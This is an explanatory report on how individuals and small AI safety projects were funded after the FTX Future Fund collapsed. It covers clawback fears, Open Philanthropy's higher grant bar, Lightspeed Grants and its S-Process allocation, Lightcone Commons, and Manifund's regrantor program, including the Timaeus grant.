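# How small AI safety projects were funded after the FTX collapse: Lightspeed Grants, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023

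## Why money for small AI safety projects ran short in 2023

AI safety researchers try to prevent harm from advanced AI systems. Many work at universities, companies or established nonprofits, but others work alone or in teams of two or three and live on grants. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of a cryptocurrency exchange's foundation, funded such researchers quickly and on a large scale. The fund ended when the exchange went bankrupt that November. By mid-2023 individuals and small teams depended mainly on three other sources: the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a new round called Lightspeed Grants, and a new program at Manifund, a platform for charitable funding. Grantmakers at all three said they could have used more money.

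### The funders and what a small grant paid for

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was the largest funder of AI safety in 2023. Most of its AI safety money went to organisations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), funded mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also favoured organisations. Its median AI safety grant was $100,000, according to Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023).

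The LTFF made smaller grants, with a median of about $25,000 for AI safety by McAleese's count. It was one of four donation funds at EA Funds, an organisation in the effective altruism (EA) movement, whose members try to use their money and careers to do the most good. The LTFF took donations from the public and from larger funders, including Open Philanthropy, and gave the money to people who wanted to retrain, change career or do independent research.

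The FTX Future Fund (2022) published examples of grants of this size. Andi Peng received $42,600 for salary and computing costs while working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their users intend. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for AI safety research. More than twenty university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for a summer of research or study, mostly in AI safety. Without a grant like this, recipients would often have spent the next few months at another job instead of on research.

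### What the Future Fund gave, and what it left unpaid

The Future Fund opened in late February 2022 and aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, across biosecurity, effective altruism, AI and several other fields. Of these, 76 went to AI, for a total of about $20 million. The fund's three methods produced very different grants.

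| Method | Grants | Total | Grants under $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | about $31M | 110 |
| Open call for applications | 69 | about $26M | 6 |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | about $73M | 3 |

Regranting meant giving other people budgets and letting them find the projects. The fund recruited more than 100 regrantors and gave each a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. Regrantors recommended promising people, and staff checked each recommendation for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, usually approving it within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants and topped up the budgets of those it trusted. By June, more than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had spent their full budgets and received more.

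Staff judged that most of the regrants were opportunities they would not otherwise have known about, and they spent less than half as much time per dollar on regranting as on the open call, which had brought in over 1,700 applications in three weeks and funded 4% of them. The table also shows that regrantors made 110 of the fund's 119 grants under $50,000. Those 119 grants cost only about $2 million in total. Another donor could have replaced that sum fairly easily, but it was harder to replace a hundred people who had the contacts to find the recipients and the authority to back them.

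The Future Fund's figures do not support Manifund's later claim, made while promoting its own regranting program, that the fund distributed about $100 million through regrantors in six months. The fund set aside more than $100 million for its regranting trial, but regrantors had granted only about $31 million by mid-June. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund's awards through all methods totaled $160 million by 1 September. Even if all the money added over the summer had gone through regrantors, they would have granted about $59 million by then, with about a month of the trial left.

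The staff of the FTX Future Fund and its adviser William MacAskill had resigned by the time FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote in their resignation letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments, but they did not name a sum. Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) reports that one recipient, Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge, had to drop out when his FTX funding fell through.

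People who had already received their money worried instead that the bankruptcy estate would demand it back. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, who posts as Molly, explained the law in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022). Under US bankruptcy rules, the estate could try to recover payments made in the 90 days before the filing, from about 11 August. It could also go back two years if it alleged that FTX had moved assets out of creditors' reach, but that claim is harder to prove and more likely to target large or irregular transfers. Recipients could contest either claim in court, so McAleese's remark that many late donations "had to be returned" is too strong. Grantees still waiting for money under a binding agreement might count as unsecured creditors, with no assurance of being paid.

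In February 2023 FTX's new management asked recipients of FTX payments to return the money by the end of the month (Brownell, 2023). The estate pursued the largest donations first. By 2024 it had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to the court-appointed examiner, quoted in *FTX Examiner Report* (Molly, 2024). The estate's lawyers had concluded that the smallest donations were not worth pursuing, but Molly knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received demand letters.

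*The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that the deadline for filing claims passed in November 2024, after which most grantees the estate had not sued were safe, at least under US law. For the two years before that, a careful grantee had reason to leave FTX money in the bank, which made the shortage worse than the unpaid grants alone would suggest. Some grantees also had moral doubts. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, on the blog Aceso Under Glass, is a grantee's own account of receiving $33,000, still having about $6,000 of it after the deadline, and deciding that keeping stolen money would be wrong whatever the law allowed.

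Emergency help came within weeks. Nonlinear, a small organisation that supports AI safety projects, offered bridge grants of under $10,000. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees* (2022), Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees in AI, biosecurity and EA community-building to apply through a short form. People who wanted to set their FTX money aside could also apply, but staff did not expect to offer insurance against repayment claims. Open Philanthropy said it would judge each project by its usual standard, with some allowance for the value of stability, and warned that a sizeable fraction might not meet it. It eventually recorded $753,162 in career-transition support for individuals who needed to change plans, which excludes grants to organisations from the same program. That sum would have covered about twenty grants the size of Kwa's.

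### Higher bars, more applicants

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but the collapse changed what it was willing to fund. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (2022), its co-founder Holden Karnofsky announced a pause on most new "longtermist" commitments, which covered work on the long-run future, including AI safety. He said Open Philanthropy would raise its standard for grants because projects that had relied on FTX would now seek its funding, a fall in the price of Meta stock had cut its available capital, and the community asking for money kept growing.

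*We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023) announced the new bar in January. Karnofsky and his colleagues had ranked nearly all their longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, sorted them into tiers, and worked out how much they would spend if they funded everything down to a given tier. They decided to fund tier 4 and better. Tier 5 grants could also qualify under certain conditions, such as not taking too long to investigate. About 40% of the money from those 18 months would have met the stricter test and about 70% the looser one. Karnofsky gave 55% as a reasonable single estimate.

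He still expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects had lost their funder. The largest donor therefore had a similar budget but more projects seeking money, so a project that would easily have been funded in 2021 could now be rejected even if it was just as good.

The number of people seeking grants had also grown for reasons other than projects losing their FTX funding. In the discussion under John Wentworth's *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023), one commenter argued that the Future Fund's low bar for grants, and the expectation of more money to come, had drawn people into the field faster than it would otherwise have grown, and those people stayed after the money was gone. Another commenter left Waymo in March 2023, after layoffs and a hiring freeze, and began researching the inner workings of AI models. A third left Amazon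 after layoffs there, and felt that GPT-4's release in March made safety work more urgent. These are only anecdotes, but another commenter estimated that the number of researchers was growing by about 30% a year while AI safety funding had stayed flat for two years. If both figures are right, money per researcher fell by about 40% over those two years.

Nonlinear's next project, the Nonlinear Network, shows demand more directly. It let people share one application with many donors at once, about 30 when Nonlinear published *Apply to >30 AI safety funders in one application* (2023). Its first round closed in late May 2023 with roughly 500 applications. Most of the applicants had not applied to other EA funders such as the LTFF, so the number of applications existing funders received understated how many people wanted money.

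Not all five hundred applications were for projects worth funding. Claire Zabel, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, objected to the network's design for this reason in *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*. In her experience, a substantial fraction of rejected longtermist applications looked harmful, not just poor value, and an applicant who can reach enough donors will eventually find one who misses the problem.

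### Money or grantmakers' time

Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher living on an LTFF grant, published his post in July 2023. He wrote that grantmakers had told him for years that they had more money than good projects to fund, but that this had reversed in the past month or two. He cautioned that he was not a grantmaker and was passing on casual conversations. He had heard that Lightspeed had received far more promising applications than it could fund, and that the LTFF could not afford all the grants it wanted to make. He did not know whether the shortage would last.

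He therefore advised anyone with a large sum who had held back because the field seemed rich to give now. He thought taking a well-paid job in order to donate might again be sensible, but only for those willing to bet that the shortage would persist. Applicants might do better by asking for less, although grantmakers had previously complained that people asked for too little. He also thought that grants for retraining, junior researchers and recruitment now made much less sense to funders. This was especially bad for small applicants, because retraining was a large part of what small grants paid for.

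Several people with better information agreed with him. A representative of the LTFF confirmed that it could use more money, and people connected with two research organisations, FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety, said the same of theirs. All three organisations had an interest in attracting donations, which is a reason for some caution. Commenters mainly corrected him on timing, as they thought the shortage had begun months earlier, with the FTX collapse.

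Others doubted that money was the limit. One commenter had asked Open Philanthropy staff about this at an EA conference, and they said they had too few qualified AI safety grantmakers to hand out money fast enough. McAleese, replying under Wentworth's post, supported this with figures for AI safety grants in 2022.

| | Open Philanthropy | LTFF |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 53 | 135 |
| Median grant | $239,000 | $19,000 |
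| Average grant | about $1.3M | $38,000 |
| Total | over $70M | about $5M |

The LTFF made more than twice as many grants with about a fourteenth of the money, and its grantmakers worked part-time. McAleese argued that a $10,000 grant and a $1 million grant probably take a similar amount of work to assess and administer. If so, a funder short of staff can give out far more money by backing a few large organisations. He also suggested that a well-known organisation might find it easier to get $1 million from Open Philanthropy than an individual would to get $10,000 from the LTFF. The LTFF's record makes that last comparison doubtful. *April 2023: Long-Term Future Fund grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that from January 2022 to April 2023 the fund accepted 37% of all applications, and half of those it did not reject at first sight.

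One person replied that money was the constraint, since Open Philanthropy had publicly raised its bar because less money was available. Money and grantmakers' time could both have been constraints, in different parts of the market. At its 2022 average grant size, Open Philanthropy could give away $5 million in about four decisions, while the LTFF needed about 130. Open Philanthropy therefore had enough money to fund every small project in the field but not enough time to find and judge them, while the LTFF was set up to judge them but was running out of money. Karnofsky's rule for tier 5 grants reflected both limits, since a borderline project could pass only if it was quick to check. A request for a six-month stipend from an unknown person is seldom quick to check relative to the amount requested.

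McAleese similarly thought that small projects and individuals were shorter of money than organisations. His suggested remedies included moving more money to funds that make small grants and hiring more evaluators, full-time if possible. Another commenter disagreed with this division and thought that funding depended on whether grantmakers already knew the applicant. The two explanations overlap considerably, because the people funders know are also the ones who get money to start organisations.

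While insiders argued over the cause, people outside these conversations often did not know there was a shortage. An alignment researcher described the consequences in *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency* (August 2023). The researcher had spent about six months asking people in the field whether to keep doing research or to earn money and donate it. Nobody said that the field was short of funds, and they gave the impression that the crunch after FTX had probably been temporary. Low salaries and unfilled posts were signs of a shortage, but not strong enough to correct that impression. The researcher therefore began a project before its grant came through, and never received the grant.

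When Nonlinear announced its network, it encouraged people to apply because, it said, EA funders did not get enough applications and many funded over half of those they received. But the LTFF, one of the funders it pointed to, accepted only 37% of all its applications in the sixteen months to April 2023.

The researcher asked each funder to post a couple of lines every month or every few months, giving the number and total value of requests received, how much it expected to fund, and how much it would fund if it had more money. Even saying that money was tight would help, in the researcher's view. Staff at Lightspeed and Manifund replied in the comments with their own figures. Lightspeed had about 600 requests and enough money for only a small share of the good ones.

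## Lightspeed Grants: how the round worked and what it paid out

Those Lightspeed figures came from Oliver Habryka, who had announced the round in early June 2023. Habryka heads Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, and he had spent more than five years making grants at the LTFF and SFF. Jaan Tallinn was the main funder. The round had a budget of $5 million. Applicants could ask for between $5,000 and $5 million, and the deadline was 6 July.

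Habryka wanted to fix two problems with existing grantmaking. Funders often took months to reply and sent no updates in the meantime, so someone proposing a short project could wait longer for the money than the project would take. Donors also held back to see whether someone else would pay first, which Habryka called "donor-chicken". Waiting may save a donor money, but the project cannot hire or plan until someone agrees to fund it.

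Applicants had to explain what their project was, why it was a good idea and why they were suited to it. Habryka expected the form to take one to two hours, and he held weekly video calls where people who tended to overthink could fill it in alongside others. Individuals could apply, and so could groups without charitable status. If necessary, a fiscal sponsor called Hack Club Bank would handle the legal side for these groups.

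Habryka planned to answer all applicants within 60 days, around the start of August. One commenter wrote that EA organisations often missed such deadlines, which harmed applicants' mental health, and asked why this round would be different. Habryka called the criticism fair but was confident about August because the evaluation schedule depended on it.

Lightspeed had the same main donor as SFF and a similar method. Habryka described it as a kind of spin-off, meant partly to give Tallinn and other funders competing ways to distribute their money. Lightspeed had about five evaluators of its own, none of whom served in SFF's previous or next round, so a project that applied to both was judged by different people.

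### How the S-Process divides the money

For each project, an evaluator draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The curve usually slopes downward. The first $30,000 might pay a researcher's salary, for example, and the next $30,000 an assistant who would add less. Taken together, the curves give the order in which that evaluator would spend any sum of money. Funders read the evaluators' reasoning and decide how much each evaluator should direct. An algorithm then does the following:

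1. It spends each evaluator's budget as if that evaluator were the only one.
2. Where several evaluators have paid for the same part of a project, it refunds the excess. If four evaluators each gave a project $1,000, the project keeps $1,000 and each evaluator gets $750 back.
3. It spends each refund on that evaluator's next choices.
4. It repeats these steps until the refunds shrink to almost nothing.

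Suppose evaluators A and B each have $100,000, and both would give project X $60,000. A would give the remaining $40,000 to project Y, and B would give theirs to project Z. Since X needs only $60,000 in total, A and B each get $30,000 back, which A spends on Y and B spends on Z.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's first allocation | $60,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| B's first allocation | $60,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
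| A's share after the refund | $30,000 | $70,000 | $0 |
| B's share after the refund | $30,000 | $0 | $70,000 |
| Project receives | $60,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |

If A and B had acted separately, X might have received $120,000, or nothing if each had expected the other to fund it. This example ends after one refund, but many cases take longer. If Y could use only $40,000, A's refund might go to Z as well. A and B would then overlap on $30,000 of Z's funding, each would get $15,000 back, and the algorithm would run again.

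Y received $70,000 although B gave it nothing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) said that the S-Process generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. This helps unknown people with unusual applications, because they have to convince only one evaluator. But one evaluator's mistake can be enough to fund a bad project, which is similar to Claire Zabel's worry about applicants who reach many donors at once. Funders could guard against such mistakes by changing how much they gave, or withdrawing, after reading the evaluations.

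### Venture grants and the 14-day promise

Applicants who could not wait until August could opt into venture grants and explain the urgency. A separate group of evaluators could then pay them immediately, and Lightspeed promised them a response within 14 days. Habryka was less confident about meeting this deadline than the August one, and thought meeting it might mean rejecting a lot of people.

To start sooner, he used the evaluators from SFF, which already had a program of "speculation grants". The program gave trusted people their own budgets to spend on projects before a round was decided. Lightspeed let them spend those budgets on its applicants and planned to raise or lower each budget afterwards, according to how valuable the grants looked.

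SFF treated a speculation grant as an advance on the full round's recommendation. AI Impacts, a research group, received $72,000 this way before SFF recommended that Tallinn give it $179,000, so it was due another $107,000. If the advance was larger than the later recommendation, the recipient kept it and got nothing more, so a speculation grantor could guarantee a project a minimum amount.

On 29 July, 23 days after the deadline, Lightspeed emailed the more than 200 main-round applicants who had also opted into venture grants, about a third of all applicants. It told them that the time for venture grants was over and that any money would now come through the main round. Those who had heard nothing until then had not received the quick answer they had signed up for, and some had presumably opted in because they needed one.

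The main round kept closer to its schedule. In the July email, Lightspeed expected to send decisions on 14 August and money by the end of the month. One applicant, who wanted to monitor wastewater for disease in places such as Nigeria, complained months later that he had still heard nothing. Habryka found that an email sent to the applicant on 8 August had bounced. At least some decisions therefore went out about a month after the deadline and a few days after the promised start of August. That was faster than the months-long waits Habryka had complained about.

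### About 600 requests

Applicants named both a default amount and a maximum. The default amounts totaled about $150 million and the maximums about $350 million. The average default request was about $250,000, far more than a stipend for one researcher, though a minority of very large requests raised the average.

Habryka found $15 million to $20 million of grants that he would have made by the standard he had used at SFF and the LTFF. He thought he might have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time. He expected the round to distribute between $5 million and $10 million. These were one evaluator's judgements, but he had years of experience with both funds, and his estimate is more informative than the total requested. By his standard, most of the money requested was for projects that Lightspeed should have turned down even with an unlimited budget. Even so, the figures support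 what Wentworth had heard about Lightspeed.

Lightspeed recommended 95 grants, about 16% of the number of requests. One rejected applicant had compared the $5 million budget with the $150 million requested and concluded that Lightspeed could fund only about 3% of applications. But that figure is the share of dollars requested, and the share of applications could be much higher because a funder can choose small requests or pay for part of a large one. Lightspeed also had more money than the applicant assumed.

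### Who received the money

At Tallinn's request, the Survival and Flourishing Fund published the Lightspeed results alongside its own for the second half of 2023. Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million, nearly twice its original budget and near the top of Habryka's forecast. That is roughly half to two-thirds of the $15 million to $20 million he had identified, though the recipients may not all have been his own choices.

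Lightspeed awarded about $5.67 million in a first tranche and $3.95 million in a second. Of the 95 grants, 27 were entirely in the second tranche, so some successful applicants probably learned of their money after the August decisions. Lightspeed added slightly less than the combined $9.62 million because four recipients had already received speculation grants that replaced their second-tranche awards, worth about $450,000 in total.

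| Recipient | Grants | Total | Median grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established organisations and their teams | 27 | $4.94M | $166,000 |
| Individuals and small projects | 68 | $4.68M | $45,000 |

The division is approximate because some of the small projects were young organisations. The median across all 95 grants was $54,900, so Lightspeed's typical grant size was between those of the LTFF and SFF.

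The two smallest grants were $1,000 each, one for tools for interpretability (the study of what happens inside an AI model) and one for policy work on AI and biology. An AI safety group in Aachen got $3,000, and "Hu Alignment Upskilling" got $10,600. Several people received roughly a year's modest salary or less for research, including $50,300 for "Jose Interpretability Research" and $60,000 for "Farnik Interpretability". Some individual projects received much more. "Payor Alignment Research" got $266,000, and "Schnabel AI Safety Litigation" got $404,200, which was more than most of the organisations received.

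Lightspeed also funded advocacy. It gave $88,900 to a campaign for a moratorium on AI development and $20,000 to PauseAI, a group with a similar aim. Some grants had no obvious connection to AI. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who writes the blog Aceso Under Glass, received three grants totaling $101,800, including one for work on vegan nutrition.

The largest grants to organisations went to the alignment research group Orthogonal ($493,000), FAR AI ($472,577) and Palisade Research ($401,627). Three teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism received $405,000 between them. The LTFF received $197,659, which it could pass on in smaller amounts.

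Lightspeed made 42 grants of less than $50,000, totalling about $820,000, or less than a tenth of its money. The FTX Future Fund had made roughly three times as many by June 2022. The rest of Lightspeed's budget went to larger grants, and funding even a few more organisations at that level could use up money that would have supported dozens of individuals.

SFF's own process recommended $9.16 million in the same period, slightly less than Lightspeed. Tallinn was the largest funder of both. Lightspeed settled its amounts first, and SFF took them into account to avoid funding the same thing twice. This solved part of the donor-chicken problem, mainly because both programs relied on Tallinn, but that reliance also left applicants dependent on his plans.

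Tallinn reported in *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (2024) that his donations had funded $44 million of grants in 2023. He had pledged $23.8 million, which he calculated as 20,000 times the year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether. The Lightspeed total is equivalent to about a fifth of the $44 million, and the part for individuals and small projects to about a tenth. His ten largest donations, of $909,000 or more each, all went to organisations and universities, including $1.73 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which ran Lightspeed.

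### Lightcone Commons

When he announced Lightspeed, Habryka expected that future rounds would probably be larger. No second round seems to have followed. Traders on a prediction market mentioned in the comments had given one a 30% chance of happening before the end of 2024.

The method returned in the summer of 2026 on a new platform, which Habryka introduced in *Lightcone Commons* (2026). Lightcone Commons lets anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year see applications, choose evaluators and split costs with other donors. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with further rounds every three months. Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders matched it. Dustin Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million, and two anonymous donors at least $5 million between them. The LTFF, which was closing, and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund each planned to give about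 $2 million. If they all gave these amounts, Tallinn would supply about 40% of the round, so the Commons would depend on him less than Lightspeed had.

Funders pay 3% to the platform and 2% to the evaluators on top of each grant, so a $50,000 grant costs them $52,500. Lightcone waived both fees for the LTFF. Paying evaluators should make them easier to recruit, but it also gives them a financial reason to win funders' trust and direct as much money as they can.

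Habryka also changed the rule for shared costs. In the 2023 example, evaluators who wanted to fund the same project each paid an equal share. On the Commons, they pay in proportion to their budgets. If an evaluator with $150,000 and another with $50,000 both want a project to have $40,000, they contribute $30,000 and $10,000.

Other changes address the burden on evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who had served in four SFF rounds, described the latest of them in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026). SFF expected evaluators to spend about 30 hours on a round, but this one had more than 200 applications even after an initial filter, or about nine minutes each. Mowshowitz had spent longer than that, sometimes several times longer, and still thought the process was breaking down. He supported the S-Process anyway and joined the Commons as an evaluator, as did Van Nostrand.

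Evaluators on the Commons can ignore applications outside their field. Lightcone staff read every application first and give it ratings of one to five stars. One commenter asked whether these ratings would steer money according to the staff's own criteria. The concern is greatest for unknown applicants, because evaluators can skip applications and may never open one with a poor rating.

The first round was slower than Lightspeed. Applications closed on 23 August 2026, and Habryka scheduled the recommendations for two months later. When a commenter objected to the wait, he replied that later rounds would accept applications continuously and that he hoped to run them monthly, with an average wait of two to three weeks.

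For urgent cases the Commons has "direct grants", a successor to venture grants. A funder gives a grantor a budget to spend immediately, and if the next round supports the same project, the money first refills that budget. If a grantor pays a project $10,000 and the round later awards it $30,000, the grantor gets $10,000 back and the project receives the other $20,000. Habryka kept direct grants limited in the first round, but he wanted most successful applicants in later rounds to have some money within one or two weeks. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, thought the field might be returning to the loose regranting of 2022 and asked what the Commons could do to make it go better this time.

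By mid-November 2026 Lightcone Commons had decided the first round's grants and published a report on them. The next recommendations were due around 23 January 2027.

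## Manifund: individual regrantors with their own budgets

Manifund, the charitable arm of the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, let one person approve a grant alone, whereas Lightspeed used an algorithm to combine its evaluators' choices. In mid-2023 Manifund announced that it would give away about $2 million over six months through 14 regrantors, each with a budget of $50,000 to $400,000. An anonymous donor supplied $1.5 million of the total. Manifund expected to be most useful to people and organisations asking for $1,000 to $200,000.

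The donor had liked the FTX Future Fund's regranting and wanted to back particular people in the same way. Manifund already had a website, a registered charity and a payment system from an earlier project, so it could start quickly. Its staff were Austin Chen, a founder of Manifold Markets, who worked on it about half-time, and Rachel Weinberg, who built the site.

### From donor to recipient

The donor chose the five regrantors with the largest budgets: Evan Hubinger and Tristan Hume of the AI company Anthropic, Adam Gleave of FAR AI, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the FTX Future Fund. Manifund chose the others and gave them about $50,000 each, mainly from an SFF grant. It was willing to pick people who had never made a grant. Chen saw an advantage in this, since experienced grantmakers could probably find money for a good project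 elsewhere.

Ethan Perez, an alignment researcher, needed more computing power for projects he was supervising at MATS, a training program for new alignment researchers. He contacted Aschenbrenner, who gave $200,000 from his budget a couple of days later and explained his reasons in a public comment. Two months later, after looking at the projects' progress, Aschenbrenner gave another $200,000. Before paying out a grant, Manifund checked that it was legitimate, legal and consistent with the charity's mission. Under Manifund's rules, staff could veto any grant but would defer strongly to the regrantor. Staff then credited the money to the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdrew it.

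Manifund expected most grants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. Applicants who knew no regrantors could post a proposal on the site, where regrantors and the public could fund it.

Manifund did not pay its regrantors, as the Future Fund had. Chen suspected that the earlier payments had created bad incentives and looked bad, and he decided to launch first and consider pay later. Manifund also published the amount of every grant, the names of the regrantor and recipient, and the regrantor's reasons. It had far less money than the Future Fund.

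Another difference was that anyone could add money to a regrantor's budget. About forty individuals donated $95,000 through the site in 2023, but very little of it went to regrantors' budgets, because donors preferred to pick projects themselves.

### A slow start and a rush at the end

Commenting on the launch announcement, someone who had worked on the LTFF warned that regrantors might not spend much of their money. Chen replied that this was one of his main concerns. Regrantors had held their budgets for a few weeks and were making grants more slowly than he had expected. He hoped the announcement would bring in more applications.

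Manifund later added four regrantors, Ryan Kidd (a co-director of MATS), Renan Araujo, Joel Becker and Nuño Sempere. An anonymous regrantor known as Qualy the Lightbulb withdrew. Manifund also raised the budgets of Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch, who had one of the smaller budgets, by $50,000 each as a reward for the grants they had found.

In its review of the year, Manifund reported these results for the two groups:

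| | Chosen by the donor | Chosen by Manifund |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 5 | 11 |
| Budget for each | up to about $400,000 | about $50,000 |
| Total available | $1.4M | $400,000 |
| Grants they initiated | 5 | 11 |
| Grants they supported | 15 | 41 |

The regrantors with smaller budgets supported nearly three times as many grants with less than a third of the money. Manifund said this was because the donor had chosen well-known experts who were very busy, and $400,000 was too little to justify much of their time. Hubinger was the exception, with nine grants.

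Five full budgets of $400,000 would have come to $2 million, so the $1.4 million was enough only if some regrantors underspent. That seemed likely until the last weeks of 2023, when Hendrycks, Hubinger and Gleave recommended more grants than Manifund could pay for. Manifund rejected two that it would have approved at another time, and apologised to the applicants, who may have thought the money was theirs. It concluded that a budget with an expiry date encourages people to wait, and that some of the money could have gone out earlier or to better projects.

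Manifund sent $2.01 million to 54 projects in 2023, with about $1.9 million of it coming from regrantors. The average project received about $37,000, almost the same as the LTFF's average grant in 2022. Roughly three-quarters of the money went to technical AI safety. Apollo Research, a new organisation that tests AI models for deception, received $335,000 from three regrantors. Joseph Bloom received $25,000 from Abramovitch for six months of independent research, and a private donor added $25,000. Neuronpedia, then a game about interpreting AI models, received $2,500 from Chen.

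MATS received $190,000, including $150,000 from Hume. He and Hubinger both worked at Anthropic, which hired MATS graduates, so they were well placed to judge the program. Their employer also stood to gain from it.

Manifund wanted to expand, and its application to Open Philanthropy described a waiting list of qualified regrantors and about one strong new candidate a week. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Lightspeed funded it. Regranting was supposed to relieve the shortage of grantmakers' time, but Manifund could not raise the money to give budgets to the additional grantmakers it had found.

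### A regrantor's view

Becker described his half-year with a $50,000 budget in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*. He made eight grants of between $1,500 and $17,550. The largest went to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, and others paid for research on AI consciousness and a campaign for a moratorium on frontier AI. He looked for projects that other funders might miss because they were small, politically awkward or run by people who did not know they could ask for funding. He passed over projects that a more expert grantmaker could easily judge, and he reported that others funded all of them.

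He had expected his unusually large professional network to be his main advantage, but only one of the eight grants came from asking people in it for recommendations. One explanation he gave was that people do not bring ideas for new organisations to a regrantor whose whole budget is $50,000. Another was that he had met few people in person that year.

Becker also doubted that regranting would work as well with more money. Regrantors first fund the few excellent opportunities they already know about, so their later grants will probably be worse. If he is right, a program should grow more by adding regrantors than by enlarging their budgets, and its early results are a poor guide to what another million dollars would achieve.

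### Objections

The sharpest criticism of the launch concerned the $50,000 budgets that Chen and Weinberg held themselves. An anonymous commenter pointed out that Weinberg was Chen's partner, was young and had no record as a grantmaker, and asked whether Manifund was just giving money to friends. Chen replied that the two had recently married and that he had consulted the charity's advisers before hiring her. He said they needed to make real grants to build a good site for other regrantors. Weinberg agreed that the arrangement looked bad and said she had been reluctant to accept it, but she thought using the site had helped her fix many of its faults.

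Other commenters asked why $5,000 or $10,000 would not have been enough. Chen answered that $10,000 was one or two months' salary for a recipient, or about one grant. That is a reason to let staff make several grants, but they could have learned much the same from smaller grants. One commenter thought that only the anonymous donor had standing to object, and Weinberg said that Manifund had told the donor in advance. But most of the money for the smaller budgets came from SFF's grant, so SFF had at least as much reason to care.

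A second commenter worried that the regrantors knew too many of the same people, which would undermine the main reason for using them. He saw nobody from Africa or Latin America in the group. A regrantor replied that he lived in Latin America and that this had almost no effect on what he funded. Manifund's staff accepted the broader criticism, saying the group was extremely centred on the United States and the San Francisco Bay Area because they had recruited from the people they knew.

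Araujo, one of the regrantors added later, had contacts in South America, India and Southeast Asia. He and Becker invited nine people who were from China or had lived there to apply for research scholarships of $2,400 to $4,800. This reached people the Bay Area regrantors would probably have missed, although applicants still needed a recommendation from someone the two men trusted.

Publishing every grant exposed applicants' private affairs. The commenter from the LTFF said a grant for medical expenses should eventually be visible only to donors. Chen thought almost no information should be private, but he gave a 30% chance that Manifund would change its policy within a year. Another commenter observed that the policy was harder on people with unusual names, because anyone searching for them online would find the application.

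Manifund advised people with sensitive projects to apply to the LTFF, SFF or Open Philanthropy. These options were limited for an individual in 2023, since the LTFF was short of money and the other two mostly funded organisations. But publicity helped some applicants. Kidd said a potential funder had contacted MATS after seeing its proposal on the site.

Someone also asked by email whether FTX money was funding the regrants. The Future Fund had given Manifund $500,000 for a program that let Manifold's users direct donations to charities, and Manifund had spent about $120,000 of it. Manifund intended to pay for regrants from its other donations. It called the ethical questions about the remaining money "somewhat thorny" and did not rule out using it for something else.

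### The Timaeus grant

Manifund's favourite example of regranting is a 2023 grant to four researchers who soon afterwards founded an organisation called Timaeus. Their proposal, which Jesse Hoogland posted on Manifund, was to study how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains. They suspected that much of this structure appears in sudden changes, called phase transitions, and that finding these would make models easier to interpret.

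The money would fund a six-month test of whether the idea was worth pursuing. The team would look for transitions in models whose internal structure researchers already partly understood, write papers on the results, and assess whether the work might help people build more powerful AI. They had no other funding yet but had sent similar but broader requests to Lightspeed and SFF.

Weinberg offered to add 10% to what other regrantors gave. Hubinger, who had mentored Hoogland at MATS, then contributed $100,000. Weinberg, Kidd and Abramovitch followed, and by Manifund's count the four gave $143,200 in all. *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025), Jesse Richardson's review for Manifund, treats support from several regrantors as extra evidence that a project deserves money. But according to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* (2026), Weinberg and Kidd contributed because Hubinger had endorsed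 the project, so the evidence in this case was mostly one well-informed opinion.

Timaeus said in its launch announcement that it could use another $500,000. SFF later gave that amount, and Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* grants database lists $1,557,000 for operating expenses. In 2026 Timaeus joined with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to form Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to use AI to speed up alignment research.

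Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026) confirms the large grant that Manifund cites. Of the $160 million, $108 million is a base amount and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

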